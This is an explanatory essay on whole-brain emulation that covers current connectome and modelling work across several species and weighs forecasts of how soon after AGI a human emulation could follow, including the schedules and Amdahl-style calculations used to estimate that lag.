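# Brain emulation as a technology that advanced AI would accelerate

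## What a brain emulation is and what exists in 2026

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their interactions closely enough to behave as the brain would. "Uploading" means emulating a specific person's brain. Nobody has built a complete emulation of any animal, not even a worm.

Brain emulation comes up in forecasts about artificial intelligence because many people who have studied it expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive before a human emulation does. AGI here means AI that can do the intellectual work of human researchers in every field, so it could take on much of the remaining work. Some people think a human emulation would follow within about a year of AGI, while others think it would still take more than a decade. Much of the disagreement is about ordinary laboratory steps.

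### Emulation, simulation and whose brain it is

The usual definition of brain emulation goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses it too. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, down to a chosen level of physical detail. A neuron-level model can leave out individual molecules if this doesn't change how the neurons behave, but nobody yet knows which molecules can be left out.

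Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, so a great many different brains would be consistent with it.

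In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Max Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that large language models are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's, but told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, in May 2026 that in a sense they are.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies the report, sets minimum requirements for a model to count as a brain emulation. The model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, include different types of cell, represent each neuron by at least a simple equation, and run on the time scale at which neurons fire. "Nearly all" means 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website, and 90% of neurons in the report itself.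 Under this definition, faithfulness is measured separately, so a model can meet the requirements and still be a poor likeness of the brain.

That short list does not mention learning. Schons gives a longer list, which adds hormones and similar signalling systems, some cells that are not neurons, and changes in the wiring caused by activity. No existing model includes everything on the longer list.

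An emulation can be generic, modeling a typical brain from data pooled across many donors, or personal, modeling one individual with that person's memories and character. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains to get enough. He considers the transfer of a particular person a further, more speculative step.

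### One neuron, from tissue to code

A neuron in the part of a mouse's brain that handles vision receives signals from thousands of other neurons at contact points called synapses. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) to the neurons it contacts. To model this cell in code, researchers first give it a gene for a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film it through a microscope while the living mouse looks at things. The film records the neuron's activity, but the glow usually changes too slowly to show every spike.

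The remaining steps use dead tissue. Chemicals first fix the brain's structure in place. (Brain preservation means doing this to a person at death, or freezing the brain instead, in the hope that someone can read or revive it later.) Researchers then image the tissue using electron microscopy or expansion microscopy. In electron microscopy, a machine cuts the tissue into slices some tens of nanometres thick and images each slice with electrons. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue in a gel to as much as twenty times its original size and image it with a light microscope. An ordinary light microscope cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but in tissue swollen twentyfold that corresponds to about 10 nanometres of the original brain, which is fine enough to trace a neuron's thinnest branches. Expansion also leaves proteins in place for coloured dyes to mark,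 whereas electron microscopes produce grey images in which it is hard to tell one type of neuron from another.

The mouse neuron now exists as a small patch in each of thousands of images. Software has to decide which patches belong to the same cell, a job called segmentation. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one widely used method, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that are part of the same object. The software sometimes splits one neuron into fragments or merges two neurons into one. Correcting these mistakes is called proofreading, and it can take a person 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. After proofreading, the neuron's synapses can be listed, along with the cell on the other side of each one. Doing this for every neuron produces a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses that join them.

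Next comes the neuron model, the equations that say how the cell responds to its inputs over milliseconds to seconds. A standard simple version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one variable, the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + Σ wⱼ · sⱼ(t)

Here sⱼ(t) is the signal arriving from neuron j, and wⱼ is the strength of the synapse from that neuron, positive if it excites the cell and negative if it inhibits it. Without input, the voltage V leaks back to its resting value V₀ at a speed set by τ. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and V resets.

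The connectome shows which of the wⱼ are not zero, and the size of a synapse is some guide to its strength. The connectome does not include τ or the threshold, and a grey image gives little indication of whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Researchers adjust these values until the model neuron behaves like the filmed one, or infer them where there is no film. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments or track the separate channels that let charged atoms through its membrane, and each refinement adds more values to find. Schons estimates that even a simple neuron has between 100 and 10,000 of them.

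The equation does not account for learning, because it keeps the wⱼ fixed, while in a living brain they change. If neuron j tends to fire just before the mouse neuron does, the synapse between them often strengthens, and if it tends to fire just after, the synapse often weakens. This is an example of an update rule, which describes how synapses and neurons change over minutes to weeks. A human emulation without update rules might be able to hold a conversation but remember none of it afterward.

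The finished network needs a simulated or robotic body to supply it with sensations and carry out its movements. Researchers can test the emulation by comparing its predictions with recordings not used to set the parameters, comparing its behaviour with the animal's, and checking whether it reacts as the real brain does when they switch particular neurons on or off. The last test matters because many different parameter settings can fit the same passive recording. The field has no standard set of tests for an emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues list among its main problems.

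### What exists for each animal

The table gives the position for the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, with the results of 2026 added.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten, from different individuals | Whole-body models that crawl |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Whole-brain models that reproduce some circuits, such as feeding |
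| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | Imaged and segmented; proofreading unfinished | Models of particular circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, only partly proofread | Models of regions, such as 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, almost none of it proofread | Brain-sized simulations with estimated wiring |

On 3 September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory in Virginia, released the newest complete connectome, a map of the over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain, who work on the project at Google, say it took a decade and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

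The zebrafish is especially promising because its larva is transparent, so researchers can film most of its brain at work. Schons reported that the team behind one zebrafish project expected a full connectome in 2026. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes that project, which is valuable because it combines the wiring of about 140,000 neurons in a six-day-old fish with the activity of the same neurons while the fish was behaving. Laboratories can apply for periodic snapshots of the draft map, but they must agree not to submit papers before December 2027. Proofreading, a job of about 35 person-years, was still under way, and in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still called the fully proofread map "upcoming".

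A second zebrafish dataset, Fish1, comes from Harvard and Google. It covers 187,053 cell bodies in a seven-day-old larva and, like the first, is open to corrections from outside researchers. Its advantage is that it partly records cell type. A little over a fifth of the cells carry one of two molecular markers, which broadly separate excitatory from inhibitory neurons.

The mapped share of the brain is much smaller in mammals than in the fish. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 120,000 neurons and is about 0.2% of the brain. The human sample, from the temporal lobe, is about 0.00007% of a brain, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had finished proofreading 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

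In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, so it took about ten hours. But as Schons explains, the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model is therefore not an emulation of that man's brain, though it is useful for finding out what the hardware can do.

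The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over the next five years. "Digital twin" is a broader term than "emulation", and a model fitted to recordings but not based on a connectome would count as a simulation rather than an emulation.

### The 2025 report and the shortage of data

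The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is the first attempt in almost twenty years to survey the whole field. Its authors are Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. They divide the work into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building models from both. All three have improved a great deal since 2008. Recording, for instance, now yields about a hundred times more data per second.

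The report comes from people with a stake in the field. They hope it will draw others in, Shiu holds equity in a company called Eon Systems, and Schons's own firm coordinated the project. They are still frank about what is missing. Their main finding, an unflattering one, is that models of brains lack data, even for the smallest animals.

There is still no good emulation of the worm C. elegans, although its connectome has been available since 1986 and, as Schons points out, the computers of that decade could already run simple neuron models in sufficient numbers. Researchers have never recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, and less than a third when it crawls freely, because it bends and swings its head faster than tracking software can follow. Computing power is an obstacle for larger brains, but not the main one. Schons estimates that a mouse simulation with the simplest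 possible neurons would need about 20 GPUs and a human one about 20,000, with much of the machines' time spent moving data.

Recording neural activity is much further behind. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a complete recording would require 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human, which are about 700 times and nearly a million times the current rate. Better equipment alone would not close the gap. Fixed tissue can sit under a microscope for years, but a living brain has to survive the recording, and light does not reach far into it.

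Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that maps of large brains will become feasible well before full recordings of their activity. For a human brain, researchers would have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to make these inferences in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can collect both kinds of data and check the inferences against the recordings. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works.

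Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software, though they admit that the numbers are hard to pin down. A field this small could change quickly if it gained many capable researchers, human or artificial, at least in the parts of the work held back by a shortage of researchers.

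### Why most expect AGI first

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish could come within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first, generic human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the human emulation could easily cost ten times more and arrive 20 to 50 years later. He doubts that AI would bring the date forward much. An Allen Institute article also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it draws on Schons and Arkhipov, so it adds little independent support.

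The main reason to expect AGI before brain emulation is that many forecasts put AGI well before the late 2040s. The best available survey, in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), addresses this question only indirectly. It covered 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people with no specific expertise. It defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's, and AGI as an AI system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks.

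Of these respondents, 89% thought it unlikely that the first digital mind would come before AGI. The median probability they gave was 27.5%, but answers clustered at or near zero and around 50%, so few were close to the median.

The 89% is limited evidence about emulation, because most respondents thought the first digital mind would most likely be a machine-learning system, and some of their reasons for placing it after AGI concerned consciousness, for instance that a system can do valuable work without experiencing anything. Caviola and Saad caution that the figure may partly reflect confidence that AGI is close, combined with uncertainty about when digital minds will come, rather than a firm belief that digital minds must come after AGI. They also warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

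Respondents gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations, a category that included whole-brain emulations, could in principle have experiences, compared with 70% for machine learning systems. Asked which type would be the first to have experiences, they gave brain simulations 15% and machine learning 50%. An emulation could arrive long after AGI and still be the first system with experiences, so the 15% is not an estimate of the chance that emulation will come before AGI.

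In written comments, respondents expected emulations in the distant future or after AGI, if at all. They cited the limits of scanning and hardware, and the record of earlier projects such as Europe's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and fell short of its goals. One respondent suggested that emulation could come first only under a coordinated moratorium on AGI. Some also thought that AI could speed emulation up.

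### Where the lag starts and stops

The lag is the time from AGI to the first working human emulation. Two people can agree on every date and still give different figures for the lag if they measure it between different events.

Two forecasts of how long brain emulation will take after advanced AI may give different numbers for the same future, because they count from different AI milestones or to different kinds of emulation. Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to do the work of human researchers arrives in year 0 and superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans in every field) in year 3. A generic human emulation runs in year 8 and a personal one in year 15. The generic emulation then comes 8 years after research-capable AI and 5 years after superintelligence. The personal one comes 15 years after research-capable AI and 12 years after superintelligence.

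The starting point also depends on how AGI is defined. The definition in Caviola and Saad's survey covers almost all valuable tasks, which at least one respondent took to include work that needs a robot body. AI that can design experiments and write software might exist some time before AI that meets such a definition.

There is also no agreed test for when brain emulation has been achieved. A generic model running at 1/120th of natural speed, as the Fudan simulation did, could be a genuine emulation and a great scientific result but useless as a worker. Someone who hopes to be uploaded would count only an emulation of a particular person's brain as success.

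The lag also depends on when AGI arrives, because work done before then does not have to be done afterward. If AGI arrived in 2030, Schons's date for a human emulation, taken at face value, would be about 16 to 19 years later. For the lag to be one year, AI would have to do nearly all the work expected over that period in a single year, starting from a finished fly map, possibly a finished fish map, and perhaps a first emulation of one or the other. If AGI arrived in 2045, AI would have much less left to do in that year, and a mouse emulation might already be running.

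## The view that emulation would come within a year or two of AGI

The argument that emulation could follow AGI within a year or two is that AGI could speed up the work that would fill the decades in Schons's forecast. The few hundred people who work directly on emulation have to correct software's mistakes, design instruments and fit models. AGI could add the equivalent of many thousands of researchers to these tasks. The remaining steps would be physical, such as growing cells and imaging tissue, and a single round of each takes weeks or months.

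### Why faster science might reach emulation quickly

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog Cold Takes in 2021 that "digital people", his term for detailed computer simulations of specific people, could come within a few decades because AI that speeds up science could come first. Neuroscience on its own did not seem to him anywhere near ready. His *Digital People FAQ* divides the task of making a digital person into four parts: observing what a brain does in enough detail, writing software that reproduces it, running the software, and providing a virtual body and surroundings. He guesses that observing the brain is the hard part, and that the computers of 2021 might already have been good enough to run the software.

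In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky argues that a shortage of human minds holds back innovation. He describes AI that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology, which he calls PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He says this might be narrower than AGI, but the difference matters little for emulation. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at higher speeds and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then do the same. He thinks the resulting burst of scientific progress could "lead quickly to something like digital people".

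Karnofsky doesn't say how quickly this would happen. His term in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* is also broader than "emulation". It includes minds that descend from humanity but are unlike any human, so AI could fulfil his prediction without anyone scanning a brain. His argument works best where the obstacle is a shortage of minds, but extra researchers can't make a dish of neurons mature sooner.

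Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap with Sandberg, also expected AI to come first, but for a different reason. In 2014, he wrote that emulation would need very advanced technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he predicted that attempts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. Neuromorphic AI uses the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain.

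If AGI arose that way, the lag might well be short, because the scans and neuron models that led to the AI could also be used for emulation. But today's leading AI systems draw little on recent brain research. If AGI were built from them, most of the work on brains would remain to be done, so Bostrom's argument supports the order of the two technologies more than a short gap between them.

Chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, as summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), lists three technologies that emulation needs: scanning, translation of the scans into a model, and hardware to run it. Bostrom thought incremental progress could produce all three by very roughly the middle of the century, and he noted that the order in which they mature affects how much warning people would get. If only translation were missing when AGI arrived, emulation could follow very quickly, because translation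 is largely a software problem. If scanning were missing too, people would first have to build and run a great many microscopes. As of 2026, both scanning and translation are missing for the human brain.

### Which steps AI would take over first

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known online as davidad, has ranked the steps by how soon AI could help with them. He had earlier led a project to study the worm's nervous system, and in *Rethinking uploading given 10 year AI timelines* (2023) he presented a plan for uploading people. The plan relied on expansion microscopy, automated slicing and many microscopes working in parallel, with AI estimating the values in the neuron models from images of dead tissue.

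Dalrymple gave the ranking in a written discussion of that plan, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The other participants were Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the organiser, who posts as jacobjacob. Dalrymple said that a friendly superintelligence would speed up everything, so his ranking mainly concerns AI that comes before superintelligence.

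He put image analysis first. Once the images exist, tracing neurons through them requires no laboratory work, and people can label correct examples to train the software. Dalrymple described this step as "in the rear-view mirror" because deep learning had begun to speed it up substantially in 2017. That description was generous, since people still have to do a lot of proofreading.

The next step is modelling, which turns a map of the wiring into equations that predict the brain's activity. This is also computer work, but Dalrymple thought it needed more built-in structure than deep learning traditionally offers. A brain is an irregular web of cells with different properties, unlike the regular grid of pixels in an image. Modelling errors are also harder to spot than mapping errors. A person can often see that software has merged two neurons, but only a recording from living tissue can show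 that a model neuron fired when the real one would have stayed silent.

He placed smarter microscopy after modelling. Software would decide during imaging where to direct the beam and how to set the lenses. The microscope would then get more information from fewer electrons or photons, so imaging the same tissue would take less time or fewer machines. The AI has to control the microscope as well as interpret its data, and a bad decision may permanently lose detail if the next step destroys the tissue.

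Engineering new microscopes, and the machines that prepare and slice the tissue, is harder still. Optics, electronics and moving parts have to work together, and no simulation will predict every way a blade can crumple a slice, so somebody has to build the machine and test it.

Dalrymple thought the planning and upkeep of manufacturing would be the hardest to automate. A project on this scale would have to produce thousands of microscopes at an affordable cost, then deal with breakdowns, repairs and missing parts for as long as they ran. These problems are hard to predict and rarely resemble one another. He thought automating this work would take abilities close to those of a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without human help.

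The ranking only partly supports a short lag. AGI would handle the analysis, the modelling and most of the design, but it would not necessarily be able to run a factory. For emulation to come a year later, human workers would have to do much of the building under AI direction, or capable robots would have to arrive at about the same time as AGI. One participant in the discussion asked how long a superintelligence that appeared today would need to build up its manufacturing capacity from current tools, and nobody offered a figure.

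Dalrymple expected his own plan to take much longer than a year or two. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding, and his rough cost estimate allowed ten years for imaging alone. He had also said the uploads might be unable to form new memories, because the plan did not supply the update rules.

### Finding out what the model lacks

Sandberg raised a difficulty that does not fit neatly into Dalrymple's ranking. Suppose researchers film some living tissue, scan it, build a model from the scan, and find that the model behaves differently from the filmed tissue. The simulation software may have a bug, the scan may contain errors, or the original recording may be bad. If none of these is the problem, the researchers may have failed to measure something that matters. AI assistants could run the checks faster and many at a time. But Sandberg said that working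 out what nobody thought to measure needs deep understanding of the field and at least human-level intelligence.

Dalrymple's own main worry, for example, was the proteins embedded in cell membranes. Thinking can happen within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for chemicals to spread far, so the signals involved must be electrical except where they cross the tiny gap at a synapse. Electrical signals in the brain depend on voltages across cell membranes. The proteins control those voltages, and dozens of very different kinds may matter, so a project that recorded only the membranes' shape and connections could produce a complete map but a model that didn't work. Dalrymple was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, would be.

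It might also produce a model that seems to work. Since many settings can fit the same recording, Sandberg worried that researchers would end up adjusting parameters endlessly, even with an enormous dataset.

One participant replied that if researchers face the question of what is missing a few times a week, automating everything else might let them face it a few times a day. Sandberg suggested that researchers practise on an artificial network whose workings are known. They would use software to make it look like biological tissue, simulate a scan of it, and see whether the analysis recovers the original network. This tests the methods without using any tissue, but it can't reveal a biological factor that nobody included in the simulation.

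Dalrymple proposed testing brain models on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers can film a whole organoid while its cells are firing, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recorded activity. He expected that they could do this with many organoids. But an organoid has no behaviour, so researchers can't use one to test whether a model has kept a memory or a skill, as they could with a trained worm.

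Sandberg was speaking of AI assistants that fall short of AGI. AGI would by definition be as good as human scientists at guessing what is missing, and there could be far more of it. This makes his objection much weaker, but somebody would still have to test each guess on tissue, and those tests can go only as fast as the tissue's biology allows.

### A schedule of about a year

In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, posted a memo with a schedule for developing brain emulation after AGI. The author thinks emulation could come several years after AGI but probably not several months after, and estimates that it would take roughly a year at the least. The memo's main conclusion is that emulations would arrive too late, and cost too much to run, to affect how the transition to advanced AI goes.

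The schedule has three stages, which mostly have to happen one after another.

| Stage | Time allowed | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron models and update rules | 3 to 12 months | A few batches of laboratory-grown neurons are enough, and living brains follow the same rules |
| Validation on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | The scan records everything that matters, and one or two rounds fix any errors |
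| Scan of one human brain | 2 to 4 months | The microscopes are ready, and nothing found in the mouse fails to carry over |

The author estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time and simulations replace most experiments, but says that more realistically it could easily take over twelve. The memo's own figures for the stages add up to 7 to 20 months, so six months is slightly optimistic even as a best case. The estimate also assumes spending roughly $10 billion on equipment, mostly to make the human scan as fast as possible.

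The first stage is needed because a scan shows how a brain is wired at one moment but reveals little about how its synapses change. To find the rules governing these changes, researchers would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in controlled ways, chemically fix them at chosen times and measure the molecules inside. Measuring a neuron destroys it, so each one provides a single snapshot. Neurons take one to three months to mature, regardless of how many laboratories are growing them. The short version of this stage allows time for two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them.

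Two batches would be enough only if AI could replace most of the experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. By the memo's estimates, such simulations now cost far more per measurement than the experiments, and nobody knows how many measurements the rules require. The neurons in the dish would also have to behave like neurons in a brain, where hormones, sleep and stress affect learning. The author admits that laboratory conditions may not reflect natural brain activity.

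The mouse comes next because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers scanned a particular person and then discovered that they had failed to record an important molecule, they could not scan that brain again. For a generic emulation, they could use another donor's brain, but they would still have to repeat the most expensive step.

The schedule allows weeks to scan a whole mouse brain, which nobody has yet mapped, and then time to run the emulation and compare it with the animal's behaviour. Slow processes are awkward to check because if a mouse takes a month to learn a task, researchers need a month of observations from real mice, though they could collect these in advance. Rules worked out from human cells might not hold in a mouse, in which case the first stage would need mouse neurons as well. The author concedes that a cautious project might want to test monkeys before people, which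 would add a stage to the schedule.

Chemical preparation for the human scan takes several weeks whatever the budget, but more machines shorten the rest. A three-month scan needs four times as many microscopes as a one-year scan, or about 64,000 by the memo's figures. The world now makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The author assumes that factories would build the microscopes while the neurons were maturing. This puts the work that Dalrymple thought hardest to automate into the same few months as everything else. It also means ordering the microscopes before work on the mouse has shown what they need to detect.

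The schedule's starting point is not entirely clear, because the author asks what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow but relies on superintelligent AI to remove every obstacle that isn't physical. If superintelligence came two years after AGI, the same schedule could put emulation about three years after AGI, or sooner if AGI had made progress in the meantime.

The memo's numbers also need checking against primary sources. Its author wrote it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says that the ideas and most of the editing of the main text were human, while Claude wrote most of the appendices. Many of the detailed cost and equipment estimates are in those appendices. The main text at one point describes a four-year scan of an entire mouse brain as though it had happened. The author also expects a human brain to need several hundred times less imaging than Dalrymple budgeted in 2023, largely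 because the memo assumes a fast microscope that nobody has yet combined with the necessary tissue preparation.

According to the memo, work done before AGI would hardly shorten the lag. The author estimates that everything the field achieves by then would save half a month if AGI came in three years, or three months if it came in twenty. The reasons given are that almost nobody is studying the update rules, that progress on them may need AI close to AGI, and that better AI would soon supersede most earlier work. The three-month estimate seems too low. Researchers who had a convincing, learning mouse emulation before AGI would already have completed the mouse stage and much of the search for update rules, and those two stages take 5 to 16 months in the memo's schedule.

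### What happens if a stage fails

The case is weakest in assuming that researchers do each physical stage about once. The upper ends of the memo's ranges allow for a couple of repeats, but new kinds of research often need more, and a late failure can send the work back to the beginning. For example, if the emulated mouse learns wrongly because an update rule is wrong, researchers have to grow new neurons.

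A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Take the shortest times in the schedule, so that one round of neuron experiments and a mouse test takes 3 + 2 = 5 months. Let p be the chance that a round produces a mouse emulation good enough to justify moving on to a human. On average it takes 1/p rounds to succeed, and the human scan then adds 2 months:

average lag in months = 5/p + 2

If every round succeeds, the lag is 7 months. It averages 12 months if one round in two succeeds, 22 months if one in four does, and 52 months if one in ten does. Even at the fastest pace the memo allows, a lag of under two years requires that roughly one round in four or more succeed and that the human scan work the first time.

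Nobody knows what p would be, because nobody has taken any animal through the whole process. The effort to emulate the worm is a discouraging precedent. Thiergart noted in the 2023 discussion that groups had been trying for more than ten years and were taking longer than experts had predicted. She also noted that few people worked on it and that they had little money. AGI would ease at least the shortage of people.

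Someone who expects a short lag can reasonably respond to the calculation by proposing to run the rounds in parallel. A mouse brain has about 1/2,400 of the volume of a human brain, so enough microscopes to scan a human brain could scan a great many mouse brains. If AI prepared ten different versions of the procedure, each with an independent one in ten chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeded in the first round would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A large supply of AI researchers would make it easy to try many versions at once.

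But the chances are independent only if the versions fail for different reasons. If all ten leave out the same protein because nobody suspects that it matters, all ten fail, and the extra mice save very little time. Human or AI researchers then have to work out what is missing, find a way to measure it, and wait for another batch of neurons to grow. One such omission would probably still allow an emulation within two years of AGI, but four or five, discovered one after another, would not.

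## The view that it would take more than a decade after AGI

People who expect a long lag usually agree that AGI would do the thinking quickly. But they argue that researchers would still have to grow cells, train animals, prepare tissue and build instruments, and would often need the results of one experiment before starting the next. These steps take serial time, which extra people, machines or money cannot shorten.

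Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds this view despite being unusually optimistic about how much AI will speed up biology. He used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicts that AI will deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, within 5 to 10 years, and that this could be enough to cure most mental illness. But he thinks uploading, though almost certainly possible in principle, will probably not arrive within that period.

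His 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It can direct people and control laboratory equipment, but it has no body. Powerful AI is a somewhat higher threshold than AGI, so the lag after AGI could be a little longer.

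### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei borrows his reasoning from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. Likewise, more intelligence hardly helps a project that is held up by something else, and he names five things that might hold it up.

The speed of the outside world is the most important limit for brain emulation. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Missing data can also slow a field down. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would do much better with the same measurements. Brain emulation also lacks data, because nobody can record more than a small part of a living mammal's brain in detail.

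Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, even with unlimited computing power. This matters less for emulation, because an emulation has to behave as the brain would but doesn't have to match the original's every future thought. The unpredictability does make testing harder, since a faithful copy and its original could soon behave differently.

Amodei's remaining limits are human constraints and physics. Laws, clinical trials and habits slow down technologies that already work, and an AI with good values would not simply override these constraints. Physical laws limit how many transistors fit on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

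He still expects biology to go about ten times faster. He thinks most progress in biology comes from a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that many of them could have come sooner. Scientists have known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. It took that long because they lacked insight, which AI could supply. Many such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

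He stops at tenfold because experiments and hardware take time, and researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what nobody can work out by logic. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both would mean progress at least a hundred times faster than today's, but the second is much harder to believe because a single year leaves too little time for the necessary trial and error.

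For a single project, the number of experimental rounds that must be done one after another matters more than the average rate of progress. If emulation needed 20 rounds and each took six months, the experiments would take ten years even if AI did all the thinking between rounds instantly. The one-year schedule for emulation allows only a few rounds at each stage.

### Why gains in one step may not carry over to the next

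Schons estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, and considers whether AI could bring it sooner. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that these gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. For example, if a project had ten steps of equal length and AI made eight of them a hundred times faster, the whole project would be only about five times faster, because the other two steps would take as long as before.

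Errors are also more likely in a long chain of steps. If a project has 30 steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Otherwise, researchers have to find out which step failed and repeat at least part of the work.

Experience with fish suggests that the experiments needed for brain emulation can take many attempts. Schons reports that researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google needed hundreds of attempts, over about five years, to record some 70,000 neurons in a behaving zebrafish larva and then image the same animal's brain. AI might have prevented many of the failures. But methods for recording neural activity often don't transfer between species, so some of the trial and error would start again with mice, which are slower and more expensive to work with.

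Schons gives further reasons for doubt. The work depends on skills that take people years of laboratory practice to learn, specialised equipment is expensive, and experiments on human brain tissue raise ethical problems. An accurate neuron model might also turn out to require labels for hundreds of molecules rather than a few.

AGI would weaken some of these reasons more than others. It could study recordings of every experiment in every participating laboratory, and each copy would know what the others had learned about handling tissue. People would still need manual training, but they would have an expert supervising them. The possible need for hundreds of molecular labels is a stronger reason, because researchers would have to develop and test each one on real tissue.

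### How the lag depends on physical work

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. It is only an illustration, and neither Amodei nor Schons uses it:

T = T₀ × (f/s + (1 − f)/p)

T is the lag, and T₀ is the time emulation would take without AGI. A share f of that time goes on intellectual work such as analysis, modelling and design, which AGI makes s times faster. The remaining share, 1 − f, goes on physical work, which becomes p times faster. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

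If AGI arrived now, T₀ would be about 22 years, the time left until Schons's date. If 70% of that time is intellectual work (f = 0.7) and AGI does it a hundred times faster (s = 100), the intellectual work falls from 15.4 years to about eight weeks. If physical work goes no faster than before (p = 1), it still takes 6.6 years, and the lag is about 6.8 years. If physical work goes five times faster (p = 5), the lag is about 1.5 years.

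Speeding up the thinking further would save little time. Raising s from 100 to 1,000 would save about seven weeks, while raising p from 1 to 2 would save more than three years. So people who agree on the other numbers but expect very different lags must disagree mostly about p.

With these numbers, however, the lag stays under ten years even if AGI doesn't speed up physical work at all. For the lag to exceed a decade at p = 1, physical work would have to make up at least 45% of the total, or emulation would have to be more than about 33 years away without AGI. Schons's margin of error, an extra 20 to 50 years, allows for the second possibility. The table gives the lag in years, with f and s as before.

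| Time without AGI | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 years (Schons's main estimate) | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
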